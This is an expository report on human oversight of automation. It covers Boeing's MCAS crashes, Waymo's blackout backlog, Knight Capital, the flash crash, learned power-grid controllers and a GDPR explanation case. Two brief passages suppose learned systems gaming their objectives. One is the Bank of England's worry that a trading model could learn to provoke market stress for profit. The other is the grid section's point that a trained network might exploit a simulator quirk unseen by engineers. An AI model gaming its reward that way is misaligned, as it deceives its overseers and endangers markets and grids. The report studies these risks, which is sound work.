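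Training should cover the errors that a particular system is known to make, because general familiarity may not be enough. In a study of psychiatric treatment decisions that Barot describes, clinicians who knew such systems better were less likely to follow a recommendation, whether it was right or wrong. They would have caught more errors but also overturned more sound advice. Practice on cases with known answers lets reviewers learn to tell right recommendations from wrong ones, and managers can keep testing them by slipping such cases into their ordinary workload. If a reviewer catches 50 of 100 planted errors, their true detection rate is roughly 40 to 60 per cent. Without planted cases, a reviewer who sees two real errors a day would need about ten weeks of work to encounter 100, and nobody would know which cases contained them.

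Managers also need to know how many overrides are right. They can have experienced staff decide a random sample of overridden cases again, without telling them which answer came from the machine. If fewer than half of the overrides are right, and both kinds of mistake are equally serious, the reviewers are making decisions worse. The experienced staff may share the reviewers' blind spots, so the true outcome is a better check where it eventually becomes known, as when a loan is repaid. Managers should calculate the results for each reviewer separately, because an average over all the judges in the bail study would have hidden the one in ten whose overrides improved on the algorithm.

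## Taking over in time in transport and automated trading

Someone who reviews loan or welfare cases can usually put a difficult file aside until the next morning. Pilots, drivers and traders have to correct a machine while it keeps acting, and the right correction may come too late to help. A takeover succeeds only if

time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act < time to harm,

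where the time to harm runs from the start of the fault to the last moment at which the right action would still prevent the damage.

Suppose a car is driving itself at 30 metres a second (108 kilometres an hour) and its software fails to detect a stopped lorry 150 metres ahead. Hard braking takes 60 metres, so the person in the driving seat must start braking within 90 metres, or three seconds. If she is watching the road, she might need one second to notice the lorry, half a second to realise that the car is not slowing, and another half second to decide to brake and press the pedal. If she is reading a message and looks up after four seconds, she will be too late to prevent the crash, however skilled she is. Even if drivers take two seconds on average, one in twenty of these failures will end in a collision if one driver in twenty takes more than three seconds.

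Some tasks happen too fast for any person to take over in time. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, give the example of balancing an electricity network within milliseconds. They would let software do this alone if people have set its limits beforehand and it has a fallback. For tasks where people are supposed to step in, Sharma and Pursiainen want the system to hand over control in time. They also warn that a stream of alerts can overload operators and delay their response.

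### The ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 article on the limits of human monitoring, Lisanne Bainbridge observed that designers often automate a task because they think people are unreliable, but leave people to do whatever the designers could not work out how to automate. That tends to include the rarest and hardest situations, and by the time one arises, the operator's skill may have faded from lack of use.

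The operator who takes over also lacks up-to-date knowledge of what the machine has been doing. Bainbridge noted that process plant operators came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the plant. An operator responding to an alarm has no time to do this. Bainbridge's final irony was that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may require the greatest investment in training.

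Psychologists now call this up-to-date knowledge situation awareness. Mica Endsley's widely used definition is perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means and anticipating what will happen next. People can watch every display and still lose track of what the displays mean. In a 1995 experiment on driving decisions, Endsley and Esin Kiris found that when a fully automated adviser failed, people who had relied on it understood their situation less well and took longer to decide than people who had been making the decisions themselves.

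### What Boeing assumed about pilots

Boeing's 737 MAX has larger engines than its predecessor, and they tended to push the nose up when the aircraft was already meeting the air at a steep angle (a high angle of attack). To counter this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. MCAS was conventional software with a few fixed rules. It acted when the pilots were flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted and a sensor showed a high angle of attack. Pilots could stop it and move the stabilizer back with the electric trim switches on their control wheels. If the sensor reading was still high five seconds later, MCAS started again.

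The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. Boeing's assumptions about pilots helped make this acceptable. The NTSB, the US accident investigation agency, reports in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* that Boeing expected pilots to recognise an unintended stabilizer movement readily and correct it at once with the trim controls. If the movement continued, it expected them to follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabilizer, which includes cutting power to the trim motor. Boeing therefore rated the failure "major", a less serious category than "hazardous" or "catastrophic".

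The rating determined how reliable the system had to be. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by the KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety agency, explains that a "major" failure may occur once in 100,000 flight hours, but a "hazardous" one only once in 10 million. It estimated one sensor failure per million hours on the MAX, so a single sensor was reliable enough for a "major" rating but ten times too unreliable for a "hazardous" one. The estimate rests on one failure in a new fleet, but it shows how a belief about pilots' reactions allowed Boeing to leave out a second sensor.

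According to KNKT, Boeing followed federal guidance in expecting pilots to respond within three seconds. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, gives the figure as four seconds. Part of the guidance allows one second to recognise a fault and three more to react, which may explain the difference. However, one of Boeing's own test pilots had needed more than ten seconds in a simulator and had called the result "catastrophic". CBS News reports that this test dated from 2012 and appeared in six internal reports. Boeing did not tell the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) or its customers about the test, and the rules did not require it to.

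Boeing's simulator tests also left out most of the distractions a real crew would face. Test pilots experienced the stabilizer moving, but not the false sensor reading that would cause it in service or the other warnings that reading would set off. Boeing's pilots discussed repeated activations and judged them no worse than a single one, because they expected crews to trim out each one. In March 2016 the company raised the maximum stabilizer movement from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. Its pilots reassessed the hazard and kept the rating, but KNKT says they never simulated an unintended movement to the full new limit.

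According to the House committee, Boeing concealed the existence of MCAS from airline pilots. The pilots had learned the runaway stabilizer procedure on earlier 737s, but their training for the MAX did not cover it again.

### Eleven minutes over the Java Sea

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with 189 people on board. Its left angle-of-attack sensor read about 21 degrees too high. KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety agency, reconstructed the flight from its recorders.

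| Local time | Events |
|---|---|
| 06:21:37 | The captain asks the first officer to carry out the memorised steps for unreliable airspeed and gets no response |
| 06:22:33 | The flaps finish retracting, and the stabilizer moves nose-down for about 10 seconds |
| 06:22:54 | It moves nose-down for another 8 seconds; the crew extends the flaps further, and the long movements stop |
| 06:24:31 | The first officer says he cannot find the airspeed checklist |
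| 06:25:17 | He finds it and starts reading aloud |
| 06:25:27 | The flaps are up again; over the next five minutes MCAS activates 21 times, and the captain trims back each time |
| 06:30:48 | The captain asks the first officer to take over |
| 06:31:00 | The first of five more nose-down movements begins; they last 24 seconds in all, and the first officer trims back for 10 |
| 06:31:54 | The flight data recording ends |

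When MCAS first activated, the captain pulled back on the control column in less than two seconds, well within the assumed time. But this did not stop MCAS. He used the trim switches only after about ten seconds, and after eight the next time. KNKT considers the delay understandable because he was already holding the nose up with the column.

The false reading had also triggered the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of an approaching stall. The shaker ran for nearly the whole flight, and the two pilots' instruments showed different speeds and altitudes. The crew took this for an airspeed problem and never started the runaway stabilizer procedure. The NTSB cites research showing that competing alerts can narrow pilots' attention and delay their response, especially in emergencies they seldom practise.

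For five minutes the captain kept postponing the crash by trimming, so the time to harm depended on what he did. He did not tell the first officer how often he was trimming, and the airline's rules did not require him to describe the situation when handing over. The first officer had been busy with the checklist and did not trim enough. By the end he was pulling on the column with 103 pounds of force, while certification rules allow no more than 75 even for a short time.

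A different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault the previous evening and landed safely, so taking over was possible. That crew needed 3 minutes and 40 seconds to understand the problem. They kept trimming in the meantime, and an off-duty pilot in the cockpit warned them that the aircraft was diving. Their time is not quite comparable with the few seconds in Boeing's analysis, which were for the first correction, not a full diagnosis. But Boeing was counting on pilots to make the right correction before they understood why the aircraft was diving.

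KNKT also found problems unrelated to Boeing's assumptions. Engineers had installed a misaligned replacement sensor, and investigators could not confirm that it had passed its installation test. The captain of the previous flight had left the stick shaker out of the report.

In November 2018, after the accident, the FAA ordered airlines to add to the flight manual a description of the symptoms and an instruction to switch off the trim motor and leave it off. On 10 March 2019, the left sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 failed shortly after take-off. The crew discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them, but the aircraft was still trimmed nose-down, so they had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. About 32 seconds before impact, the recorder shows two brief electric trim inputs, which suggests that they had switched the motor back on. MCAS activated five seconds later,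 and all 157 people on board died. The crew had apparently identified the right procedure, but by then it was no longer enough to bring the aircraft under control.

Boeing had already fitted a military refuelling tanker with a version of MCAS that gave pilots more time. According to the House committee, the tanker's version used at least two sensors and moved the stabilizer only once per activation, and a pilot could disable it by pulling back on the stick. The Lion Air captain pulled back within two seconds, but this did not disable the version on his aircraft.

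### Waymo's queue in the San Francisco power cut

Waymo's robotaxis drive themselves, and nobody inside is expected to take the wheel. The cars sometimes send remote staff a request to confirm what they should do. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, according to Hoodline (2025). Traffic lights went dark, and Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing, as Bloomberg's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reported.

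The vehicles already had a rule to treat junctions with dark signals as four-way stops. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But vehicles sometimes requested confirmation before proceeding, a precaution from the company's early deployment that had worked in smaller outages. This time so many vehicles sent requests at once that a backlog formed, and some of them waited in the road and added to the congestion.

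Waymo's account does not give the number of requests or the waiting times, but invented figures show how fast a queue can grow. Suppose the staff can answer ten requests a minute and normally receive four. If a blackout raises that to 15, the backlog grows by five a minute. After 20 minutes, 100 vehicles are waiting, and the last of them will wait ten minutes for an answer that takes one person a minute to give. Even if requests then fall back to four a minute, clearing the queue takes about 17 minutes. The takeover fails, although each employee is as quick and competent as before, because the vehicles all need help at the same time. A company that sets its staffing by the average day will not have enough people.

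Stopping is a sensible fallback when a single vehicle cannot handle a situation, since a stationary car is unlikely to hurt its passengers. But when many cars stop at once, they can block buses and fire engines. Waymo eventually paused its service in the area, directed its vehicles to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves.

Waymo has since begun sending its vehicles information about regional outages so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". It also promised to revise its emergency procedures and its training for first responders. The software update should shorten the queue of confirmation requests mainly by moving vehicles up the scale of automation levels, so that in some cases they act alone instead of waiting for a person's approval. That is safe only if the confirmations rarely caught a mistake, and Waymo has released no figures on how often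 they did.

Waymo's vehicles use learned models to recognise objects and predict what other road users will do. The company did not say whether a learned model or a written rule triggered the requests, but the backlog would have formed either way. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, calls for regulators to demand proof that robotaxis can cope with an earthquake, which could damage roads and phone networks as well as traffic lights.

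### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares in 2012. Its SMARS router, which was conventional software, split each customer's order (the parent) into smaller child orders and sent them to exchanges. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the SEC, the US markets regulator, describes how the router went wrong.

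The router still contained code for a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg relied on a counter to stop sending child orders once the parent order was complete. In 2005 programmers moved that counter elsewhere and did not retest Power Peg. In July 2012 they wrote a new function for a New York Stock Exchange programme and reused the setting that had switched on Power Peg. The new code was supposed to replace the old, but a technician failed to copy it to one of eight servers, and Knight did not require anyone to check the technician's work.

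The first warnings came at 8:01 a.m. on 1 August. Before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Staff had 89 minutes to prevent the loss, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

When trading began, the seven updated servers worked correctly. The eighth received orders with the reused setting, started Power Peg, and kept sending child orders because it received no signal that the parent orders were complete. Senior staff soon saw a huge position building up in an account that held unmatched trades, but the account combined trades from several sources, so they could not tell where the position came from. Their monitoring screen did not show the account's limit, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Technicians then removed the new code from the seven updated servers,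 which made those servers run Power Peg too.

In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, almost 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold $3.15 billion it had not meant to sell. It eventually lost over $460 million on these positions, about $10 million for each minute of trading. Knight also paid $12 million in the SEC's first enforcement action under its market access rule, which requires brokers to control the risks of sending orders to exchanges (SEC, 2013).

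Staff noticed the problem quickly and then spent most of the 45 minutes trying to understand it. Disconnecting the router would have stopped the orders whatever the cause, but Knight had no procedure for when technicians should do that.

### How the flash crash spread

The fault at Knight mainly harmed Knight itself. Earlier, on 6 May 2010, automated traders had spread a disturbance through much of the US stock market in minutes. The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the futures regulator, described the event in a joint report that September.

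At 2:32 pm a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. It used a program that was set to target 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders bought many of the contracts and soon began selling them on, often to one another.

This reselling counted as trading volume. If 10,000 contracts had changed hands in the previous minute, the fund's program would try to sell 900. If the fast traders then passed contracts back and forth until volume reached 30,000, it would try to sell 2,700, even though no new buyers had appeared. In one 14-second period, these traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. The fund's program was following its instructions correctly, and as far as anyone knows, the other programs were too.

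The fall spread to individual shares because traders use the futures price to value them. Many firms' systems paused automatically when they detected the sudden movement, so that staff could assess the risk. As with the stationary Waymo cars, a pause that protected one firm caused trouble when many paused together, because it took buyers out of the market. Some sell orders were filled at the placeholder prices that dealers post when they do not want to trade, and shares in well-known companies sold for a cent. Prices had largely recovered by three o'clock. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60 per cent away from their 2:40 levels.

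How much blame the fund deserves is still disputed. The exchange that ran the futures market argued that the fund's orders were too small a share of trading to explain the fall. US prosecutors later charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, whose fake sell orders had added to the pressure that day. Whatever the fund's share of the blame, the fall spread through mostly conventional programs with simple rules, and someone who had read each one separately could still have failed to predict their combined effect.

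### Circuit breakers, order limits and kill switches

At 2:45:28 an automatic mechanism at the exchange ended the fall in the futures market by stopping trading for five seconds. Prices began to recover when trading resumed. The pause gave selling time to ease and new buy orders time to arrive, though it was far too short for a person to work out what had happened.

Longer pauses, called circuit breakers, give people time to think. In May 2010 the US market-wide breaker required a fall of 10 per cent, and the market began to recover just before falling that far. Regulators later lowered the threshold. For most of the trading day, a 7 per cent fall in the S&P 500 now stops all share trading for 15 minutes, as does a 13 per cent fall. A 20 per cent fall closes the market until the next day. A separate rule pauses trading in a single share for five minutes if its price stays at the edge of a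 set band for 15 seconds.

Pauses in trading can also make price falls worse. In January 2016 China introduced a circuit breaker that halted trading after a 5 per cent fall and closed the market after a 7 per cent fall. Investors who feared being trapped hurried to sell before the limit, and regulators abandoned the scheme within a week. On 24 August 2015 US exchanges paused trading in individual shares and funds almost 1,300 times. Traders could not value a fund properly while some of its shares were paused, so some funds fell much further than the shares they held.

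Order limits act earlier, blocking orders before they reach the exchange. The SEC's market access rule requires brokers to have controls that stop orders exceeding preset capital limits, orders of an unreasonable price or size, and apparent duplicates. Where a limit is applied matters as much as its level. Knight checked customers' orders before they reached SMARS but did not compare what went into the router with what came out. A cap on the size of each order would not have helped, because the average trade was only about 100 shares. The account that collected the unwanted positions had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it did not block any orders. If the positions had grown steadily, they would have passed that limit in less than a second, and an automatic stop at $100 million would have taken effect after about 40 seconds. A proportional reduction in the loss would have brought it to around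 $7 million.

A kill switch cancels a system's outstanding orders and prevents new ones. Anyone operating it must still notice the fault and be willing to stop a business that may be working properly for thousands of other customers. Knight had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups, but not for the router. A kill switch also leaves the firm with the positions it has already taken. A trader who buys shares and sells futures to balance the risk may be worse off if the switch blocks the second half of the trade. In aircraft and vehicles, where stopping may be dangerous, engineers may instead hand control to a simpler controller whose limits they have proved.

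### Learned models in trading

Central banks worry that trading systems built on learned models could repeat these events in forms that are harder to foresee. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that firms using such models might take similar positions and behave alike in a crisis, making price movements larger. It also raised the possibility that a model could learn that market stress is profitable and act to make it more likely, without any manager intending this. The committee was describing what more advanced systems might do and had not observed this behaviour.

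Trading programs can amplify one another's effects without any new technology, as they did in 2010. Learned models might make this worse if firms shared data or suppliers, as employers do with hiring software, or reduce it if different models reacted differently to the same news. Supervisors would also need longer to understand a fault in a learned strategy while it was happening, a concern that is more speculative but harder to guard against. They can read a rule to sell 9 per cent of recent trading volume and ask what happens when volume jumps, but they cannot read a learned strategy in the same way. Position limits and kill switches would still work, because they do not depend on knowing why a model placed an order.

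In November 2024, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, listed correlated market behaviour among the main risks of AI. In October 2025 it reported that most authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring how financial firms use AI and lacked common definitions and comparable data. Without such data, a regulator who sees many firms selling at once cannot easily tell whether they reached the same conclusion independently or are using the same model.

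## Learned controllers for the power grid

Conditions on a power grid can change as quickly as those in a market, but operators can't halt the grid for 15 minutes to decide what to do, as an exchange can halt trading. Conventional software already makes the fastest corrections. Protective relays disconnect a damaged line in a fraction of a second, and other programs adjust power stations every few seconds. Researchers are now testing whether learned models could take over the slower decisions that control room staff make over minutes or hours.

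### What a control room does

Operators must keep generation equal to consumption at every moment. If consumption exceeds generation, generators slow down and the grid's frequency drops. If it drops far enough, automatic devices cut off some customers to keep power on for the rest. Operators must also keep the current in each line below the line's thermal limit, above which the line overheats and sags. Line loading is the current divided by that limit, so a loading above 1 is an overload.

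Under the N-1 rule, the grid must also survive the loss of any one element, such as a line or a generator. Suppose two identical lines, each able to carry 100 megawatts (MW), bring 120 MW into a city. Each has a comfortable loading of 0.6. If lightning disables one, the other has to carry all 120 MW, at a loading of 1.2. It may then disconnect too and shift its power onto other lines, which can turn a local fault into a blackout. Unless the operator has a quick correction ready, the rule limits the pair to 100 MW in total.

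The usual correction is redispatch, which means lowering the output of a power station on one side of the congestion and raising the output of another on the other side. If the first station produces electricity at 40 euros per megawatt-hour and the second at 100, shifting 50 MW costs 3,000 euros an hour.

### Rerouting power with existing switches

Topology control relieves an overload by changing how the network is connected. An operator can open a line, or rearrange a substation so that its lines are split between two metal bars, called busbars, instead of all meeting at one. Han, Xu and Hill (2026) write in *Power Grid Topology Control* that the method is appealing because it needs only remotely controlled circuit breakers, which grids already have and which can often withstand tens of thousands of operations.

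Suppose lines 1 and 2 bring 90 and 70 MW into a substation, and lines 3 and 4 carry the 160 MW away. While all four share a busbar, the power divides according to the electrical properties of the outgoing routes, and line 3 takes 110 MW, 10 MW over its limit. The operator moves lines 2 and 4 to the second busbar. Line 3 now carries only the 90 MW from line 1, and no power station has changed its output. In a real grid, the flows on lines 1 and 2 would also shift, so engineers have to simulate the change first. The split also removes some protection, because line 2 can no longer supply line 3 if line 1 fails.

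A substation with six connections and two busbars has 64 possible arrangements, or 32 if mirror images count once. By the second count, five such substations together have more than 33 million.

### Training a controller in a simulator

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error, usually on a simulated grid that advances in five-minute steps. At each step the controller receives measurements, such as line loadings and busbar positions, and picks an action. The simulator works out the new flows and returns a reward, a number that the researchers have defined in advance. The training program then adjusts the controller's internal numbers so that actions with better results than expected become more likely. Over many attempts, the controller learns to make this sum as large as possible:

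r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r is the reward at each step, and γ, often 0.99, makes later rewards count for less. At that value, a reward 100 steps ahead (a little over eight hours) counts for 37 per cent as much as an immediate one.

A controller can train through thousands of blackouts on a simulated grid without hurting anyone, but it learns only about the weather, demand and faults that the simulator contains. Its reward is also a proxy for what operators want. In *Learning to Run Power Networks*, Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026) compared several rewards in simulations lasting up to 8,064 steps, or four weeks. A controller that earned one point for every step the grid kept running lasted 7,937 steps on average. A controller with a more elaborate reward, which combined costs, overloads, spare capacity and closeness to the normal network layout, lasted 4,484. The second reward covered more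 of what operators care about, but the researchers suspect that its competing goals diverted the controller from preventing a collapse.

### A decision tree copied from a neural network

A learned network can also be used temporarily to train a simpler controller, a technique called distillation. Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026), in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, tested this on a simulated grid with 14 substations, 20 lines, 6 generators and 11 points of consumption. A controller could choose among 219 actions at each step. They first trained a neural network with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common form of reinforcement learning that limits how much each update changes the controller's behaviour.

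They then ran the network and recorded the moments when at least one line had a loading above 0.85. For each moment, they drew three actions from the network's probabilities. They trained a decision tree on these examples, which selects an action through a series of yes-or-no tests, and limited it to 100 end points, or leaves. They tested both controllers on 100 episodes that neither had been trained on. Each episode ran for three weeks unless the grid collapsed first.

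| Controller | Episodes surviving 1 week | 2 weeks | 3 weeks | Average survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 26 | 8 | 3 | 5.5 days |
| Neural network | 72 | 53 | 37 | 13.5 days |
| Decision tree | 85 | 72 | 59 | 16.4 days |

The tree probably outperformed the network it copied because the network had not finished learning. At the start of training, the network chose almost at random among the 219 actions. By the end, its choices were still, on average, about as uncertain as an even choice among four actions. If the network gives the best action a probability of 60 per cent in some stressed state, it will choose a different action 40 per cent of the time, while a tree that has learned the network's most common choice will pick the best action every time.

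Dmitruka and Freivalds suggest two further reasons. The tree learned only from stressed states, so none of its 100 leaves were used for quiet periods, and yes-or-no questions suit busbar positions, which have only two values. The experiment did not separate these effects. A better-trained network might have beaten the tree, so the result does not show that simple controllers are better in general.

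An engineer can read the tree from top to bottom. The first branching point tests which busbar a particular element is connected to. One leaf near the top covers almost 90 per cent of the samples, and its action is to rearrange substation 8. The researchers also trained a random forest, which combines 100 larger trees with 190,628 branching points and leaves in total. The forest is far harder to read, and its extra size brought no benefit, since it completed 59 episodes, the same number as the single tree.

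The readable tree does not explain the network, however. It chose the network's top-ranked action in 78 per cent of test states and one of its top three in 99.9 per cent, but it relied on different information. The researchers shuffled the values of one input at a time to measure how much each controller depended on it. The network depended mainly on line loadings, especially that of line 11, while the tree depended mainly on busbar positions. This method can mislead when inputs change together, but the difference also appeared in the conditions the tree tests.

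A company that installed the tree could therefore explain the tree's decisions accurately. If the company kept using the network and showed operators the tree as an explanation, it would give them reasons the network had not used. Good performance did not require faithful copying, since the forest matched the network's top-ranked action in only 63 per cent of states but kept the grid running as long as the tree did. Relying on busbar positions also has a drawback, because the same layout can occur on a calm winter evening and on a windy night, when the flows are very different.

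In one of the episodes it completed, the tree let a line's loading rise briefly above 1.2. The simulator tolerates short overloads, so the episode still counted as a full success. On a real line, an operator would want to know how hot the metal became and whether a second fault at that moment could have started a cascade, neither of which can be determined from the number of completed episodes. The tree also let the grid collapse in 41 of the 100 episodes, on a network with six generators, compared with about 1,250 generating units on the Texas grid. Dmitruka and Freivalds recommend the tree for advice or offline testing and say any real deployment would need a fallback and separate run-time limits on the tree's actions.

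### Search without a learned decision rule

Other researchers have trained stronger controllers for a grid of the same size. The best that Zetto and colleagues tested survived 98.43 per cent of steps, compared with 91.80 per cent for a carefully tuned PPO controller. Because these figures count steps rather than whole episodes, 98.43 per cent could mean that 97 of 100 episodes ran to the end and three collapsed just before halfway. The figures also average the best result from each of four training runs, which inflates them. The distilled tree survived 78 per cent of steps, although its episodes were a week shorter.

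The 98.43 per cent controller adapts AlphaZero, a program that learned to play board games. When a line is close to overload, the controller simulates sequences of switching actions and follows the one that keeps the grid running longest. In a separate comparison, a version that searched without learned guidance kept the grid running nearly as long as the original (7,220 steps against 7,250) and needed less training. Zetto and colleagues conclude that searching ahead and using rules based on physics may matter more than the learning. Their controller also learned fastest when line loadings were its only input, whereas the distilled tree mostly used busbar positions, so controllers that rely on different information can evidently do well on the same small grid.

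A November 2026 result on a larger grid also favours search. In *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control*, Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues (2026) describe their entry in a competition on a simulated grid of 118 substations, 186 lines and 62 generators, where a simulated attacker disconnected lines without warning. Their controller uses standard optimisation methods to find promising actions, simulates the ten minutes after each one, and picks the action with the lowest combined cost of overloads, wasted renewable power and redispatch. It has no learned decision rule. It completed 189 of 208 week-long test scenarios.

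The researchers had tried adding learned components. One that proposed extra actions brought no measurable gain, and one that ranked actions only matched their hand-designed ranking. A third chose actions directly and performed worse after training than before. The researchers stress that these results apply only to the models they tried. Learned controllers won earlier competitions in the same series, in 2022 and 2023, although those controllers also relied on search or hand-written rules.

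Some of the controller's success depended on a quirk of the competition. If one of the lines that the attacker could target in a region was already disconnected, the simulator cancelled the attack there. The controller therefore kept one such line disconnected in each of three regions. In 764 additional runs, disconnecting these lines cut attacks from 2,378 to 62 and raised completed scenarios from 679 to 706. A real attacker could target another line, and the grid would be weaker because one was already disconnected.

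The researchers built this trick deliberately and explain its limits. A network trained to maximise the same score might find the trick by trial and error, and an engineer could not easily spot it in the network's internal numbers. Explicit code is easier to check. Krame Kadurha and colleagues also report an ordinary bug in their entry. On the competition's platform, one calculation kept using the grid's original layout after the controller had changed it. In these simulations at least, a controller did not have to be opaque to perform well.

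### What grid operators use

In a control room, a learned model might forecast conditions, advise an operator or run equipment in a closed loop, where the software acts, reads the new state of the grid and acts again without human approval in between. The public evidence is strongest for forecasting.

ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes how the organisation, which manages about 90 per cent of electricity demand in Texas, already uses learned models to predict how much energy the state's batteries hold and how much power large flexible customers will draw. The forecasts are updated every hour and cover up to a week ahead. ERCOT is also developing a learned tool to find errors in market prices, because its conventional rule-based checks can miss some for more than six months. It lists faster real-time optimisation and a language model that recommends emergency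 measures only as possible future uses.

Forecasts can cause harm even though they don't control any equipment. If a model predicts that batteries will hold 4,000 megawatt-hours at sunset but they hold only 2,500, operators who planned around the forecast have to find another 1,500 just as solar output disappears. They may not discover the error until they have little time left to start another power station.

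The evidence on learned systems that give advice consists mostly of trials and plans. *The impact of the growing use of machine learning/Artificial Intelligence* summarises work by CIGRE, an international association of grid engineers. In late 2022 and early 2023, CIGRE surveyed 109 people in 26 countries, 58 of them from system operators. It then examined five uses that were relatively mature or of particular interest: forecasting renewable output, assessing the grid's stability, sorting alarms, inspecting equipment from images, and managing congestion. All five can fit into an operator's existing work. INESC TEC, a Portuguese research institute that took part, says the field is still at an early stage and that forecasting is the main area of proven benefit.

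PJM, which runs a large grid in the eastern United States, reached a similar view after its trials. *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes AI as having enormous potential that "will not be fully realized overnight". GridOptions, which shows operators several plans for relieving congestion, also leaves every action to a person.

Utilities, the companies that deliver power to customers, use learned models more widely. Utility Dive, a trade publication, lists forecasting demand and weather, managing trees near power lines, and demand response, in which customers reduce or shift their consumption when supply is tight. Demand response can come close to closed-loop control if software sends commands directly to thousands of batteries or thermostats. A learned model would have control of equipment if it issued those commands, but not if it only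 predicted how customers would respond.

None of these organisations describes a learned model that switches transmission lines by itself. The evidence is incomplete, since CIGRE's survey is nearly four years old and a company can run a pilot without announcing it. ERCOT reports obstacles that make rapid change less likely. Experts hesitate to trust recommendations they cannot understand, the data are scattered and often incomplete, and few employees have experience with machine learning. Security standards from NERC, which sets reliability rules for the North American grid, also limit ERCOT's use of cloud computing.

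### New York's reporting order

Regulators have had little systematic information about any of this. *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’* (Walton, 2026) reports that New York's Public Service Commission began an inquiry on 17 September 2026 into how gas, water and electric utilities use AI. Utilities must now report on their AI operations twice a year, a requirement that *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (The News International, 2026) calls one of the first of its kind in the country. The uses that prompted the inquiry mostly have little to do with controlling the grid. *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (King, 2026) mentions facility inspections, power-cut modelling and customer service.

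Regular reports can show where utilities are becoming dependent on AI, and whether a tool bought for forecasting has started to direct operations. They are less useful for investigating a particular failure. A controller that acts every five minutes makes more than 52,000 decisions between reports, so an investigator needs the utility's own records.

Those records may not exist. In October 2026 an expert told Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand*, that most utilities would be unable to trace afterwards what information an AI system had used, what it had done and why. This is one person's judgement, not a survey result, but it describes two problems. The first is record-keeping. A utility can record what a system read and did, without understanding the model, by storing the measurements, the model version, its output and the operator's response, each with the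 time. The second, harder problem is establishing why the system acted. With complete records, an engineer could replay the distilled tree and follow each question to the action. Replaying a neural network would reproduce the action but not provide an understandable reason.

### The operators' case for automation

Grid operators have good reason to want more help. Wind and solar output changes with the weather, batteries can switch from drawing power to supplying it, and extreme weather damages equipment more often. Demand is also growing, partly because of AI. *Electric utilities can use AI to improve service*, from Stanford's Bits & Watts Initiative, reports that large data centres are asking for power faster than utilities can build lines and power stations. The existing network has to carry more, leaving less spare capacity when something fails. CIGRE says that control room staff already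 face too much data and too many manual tasks.

The strongest argument for using software is that operators don't have time to compare all their options. An operator who spent 30 seconds considering each of the 219 actions in the small test grid would need 110 minutes. In the larger competition grid, an overloaded line disconnects after a little over 15 minutes, or at once if it carries more than twice its limit. The realistic alternative to software is to rely on a few familiar responses, which may be expensive or may not work in an unfamiliar situation.

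But a fast response does not require a learned model or closed-loop control. Krame Kadurha and colleagues' controller made 99 per cent of its decisions in under 0.77 seconds, and the slowest took about ten. With an ordinary overload, that would leave an operator several minutes to compare the best plans and check them against facts the software lacks, such as a repair crew working on a line. With a severe overload, there would be no time to consult an operator, and the software would have to act alone. CIGRE warns that even where people keep the final decision, handing over more of the work can weaken their understanding of how the software's choices affect the grid, and operators who only approve plans may lose the skill to make their own.

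## Explaining a single decision after it is made

A grid operator can compare a recommended plan with the lines on her screen, but when a credit model rejects an application, the applicant usually sees only the rejection and has to ask the company for the reasons. One such request in Austria reached the European Union's highest court, which set out in 2025 what an explanation must contain.

### A refused phone contract

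A mobile phone operator refused a customer known as CK a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her ability to pay as too low. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved", which people can demand under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. The agency went to court, arguing that trade secrecy protected anything it had not already told her. It had told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data equal weight, and had sent her a score that showed very good credit.

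In October 2019 a federal court ruled in CK's favour, but the city authority in charge of enforcing the judgment decided that the agency had done enough. CK sued again, and a Vienna court asked an expert what the agency had to disclose. The expert said it had to disclose CK's data, the formula, the value she received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. The agency would also have to list the scores the same formula produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

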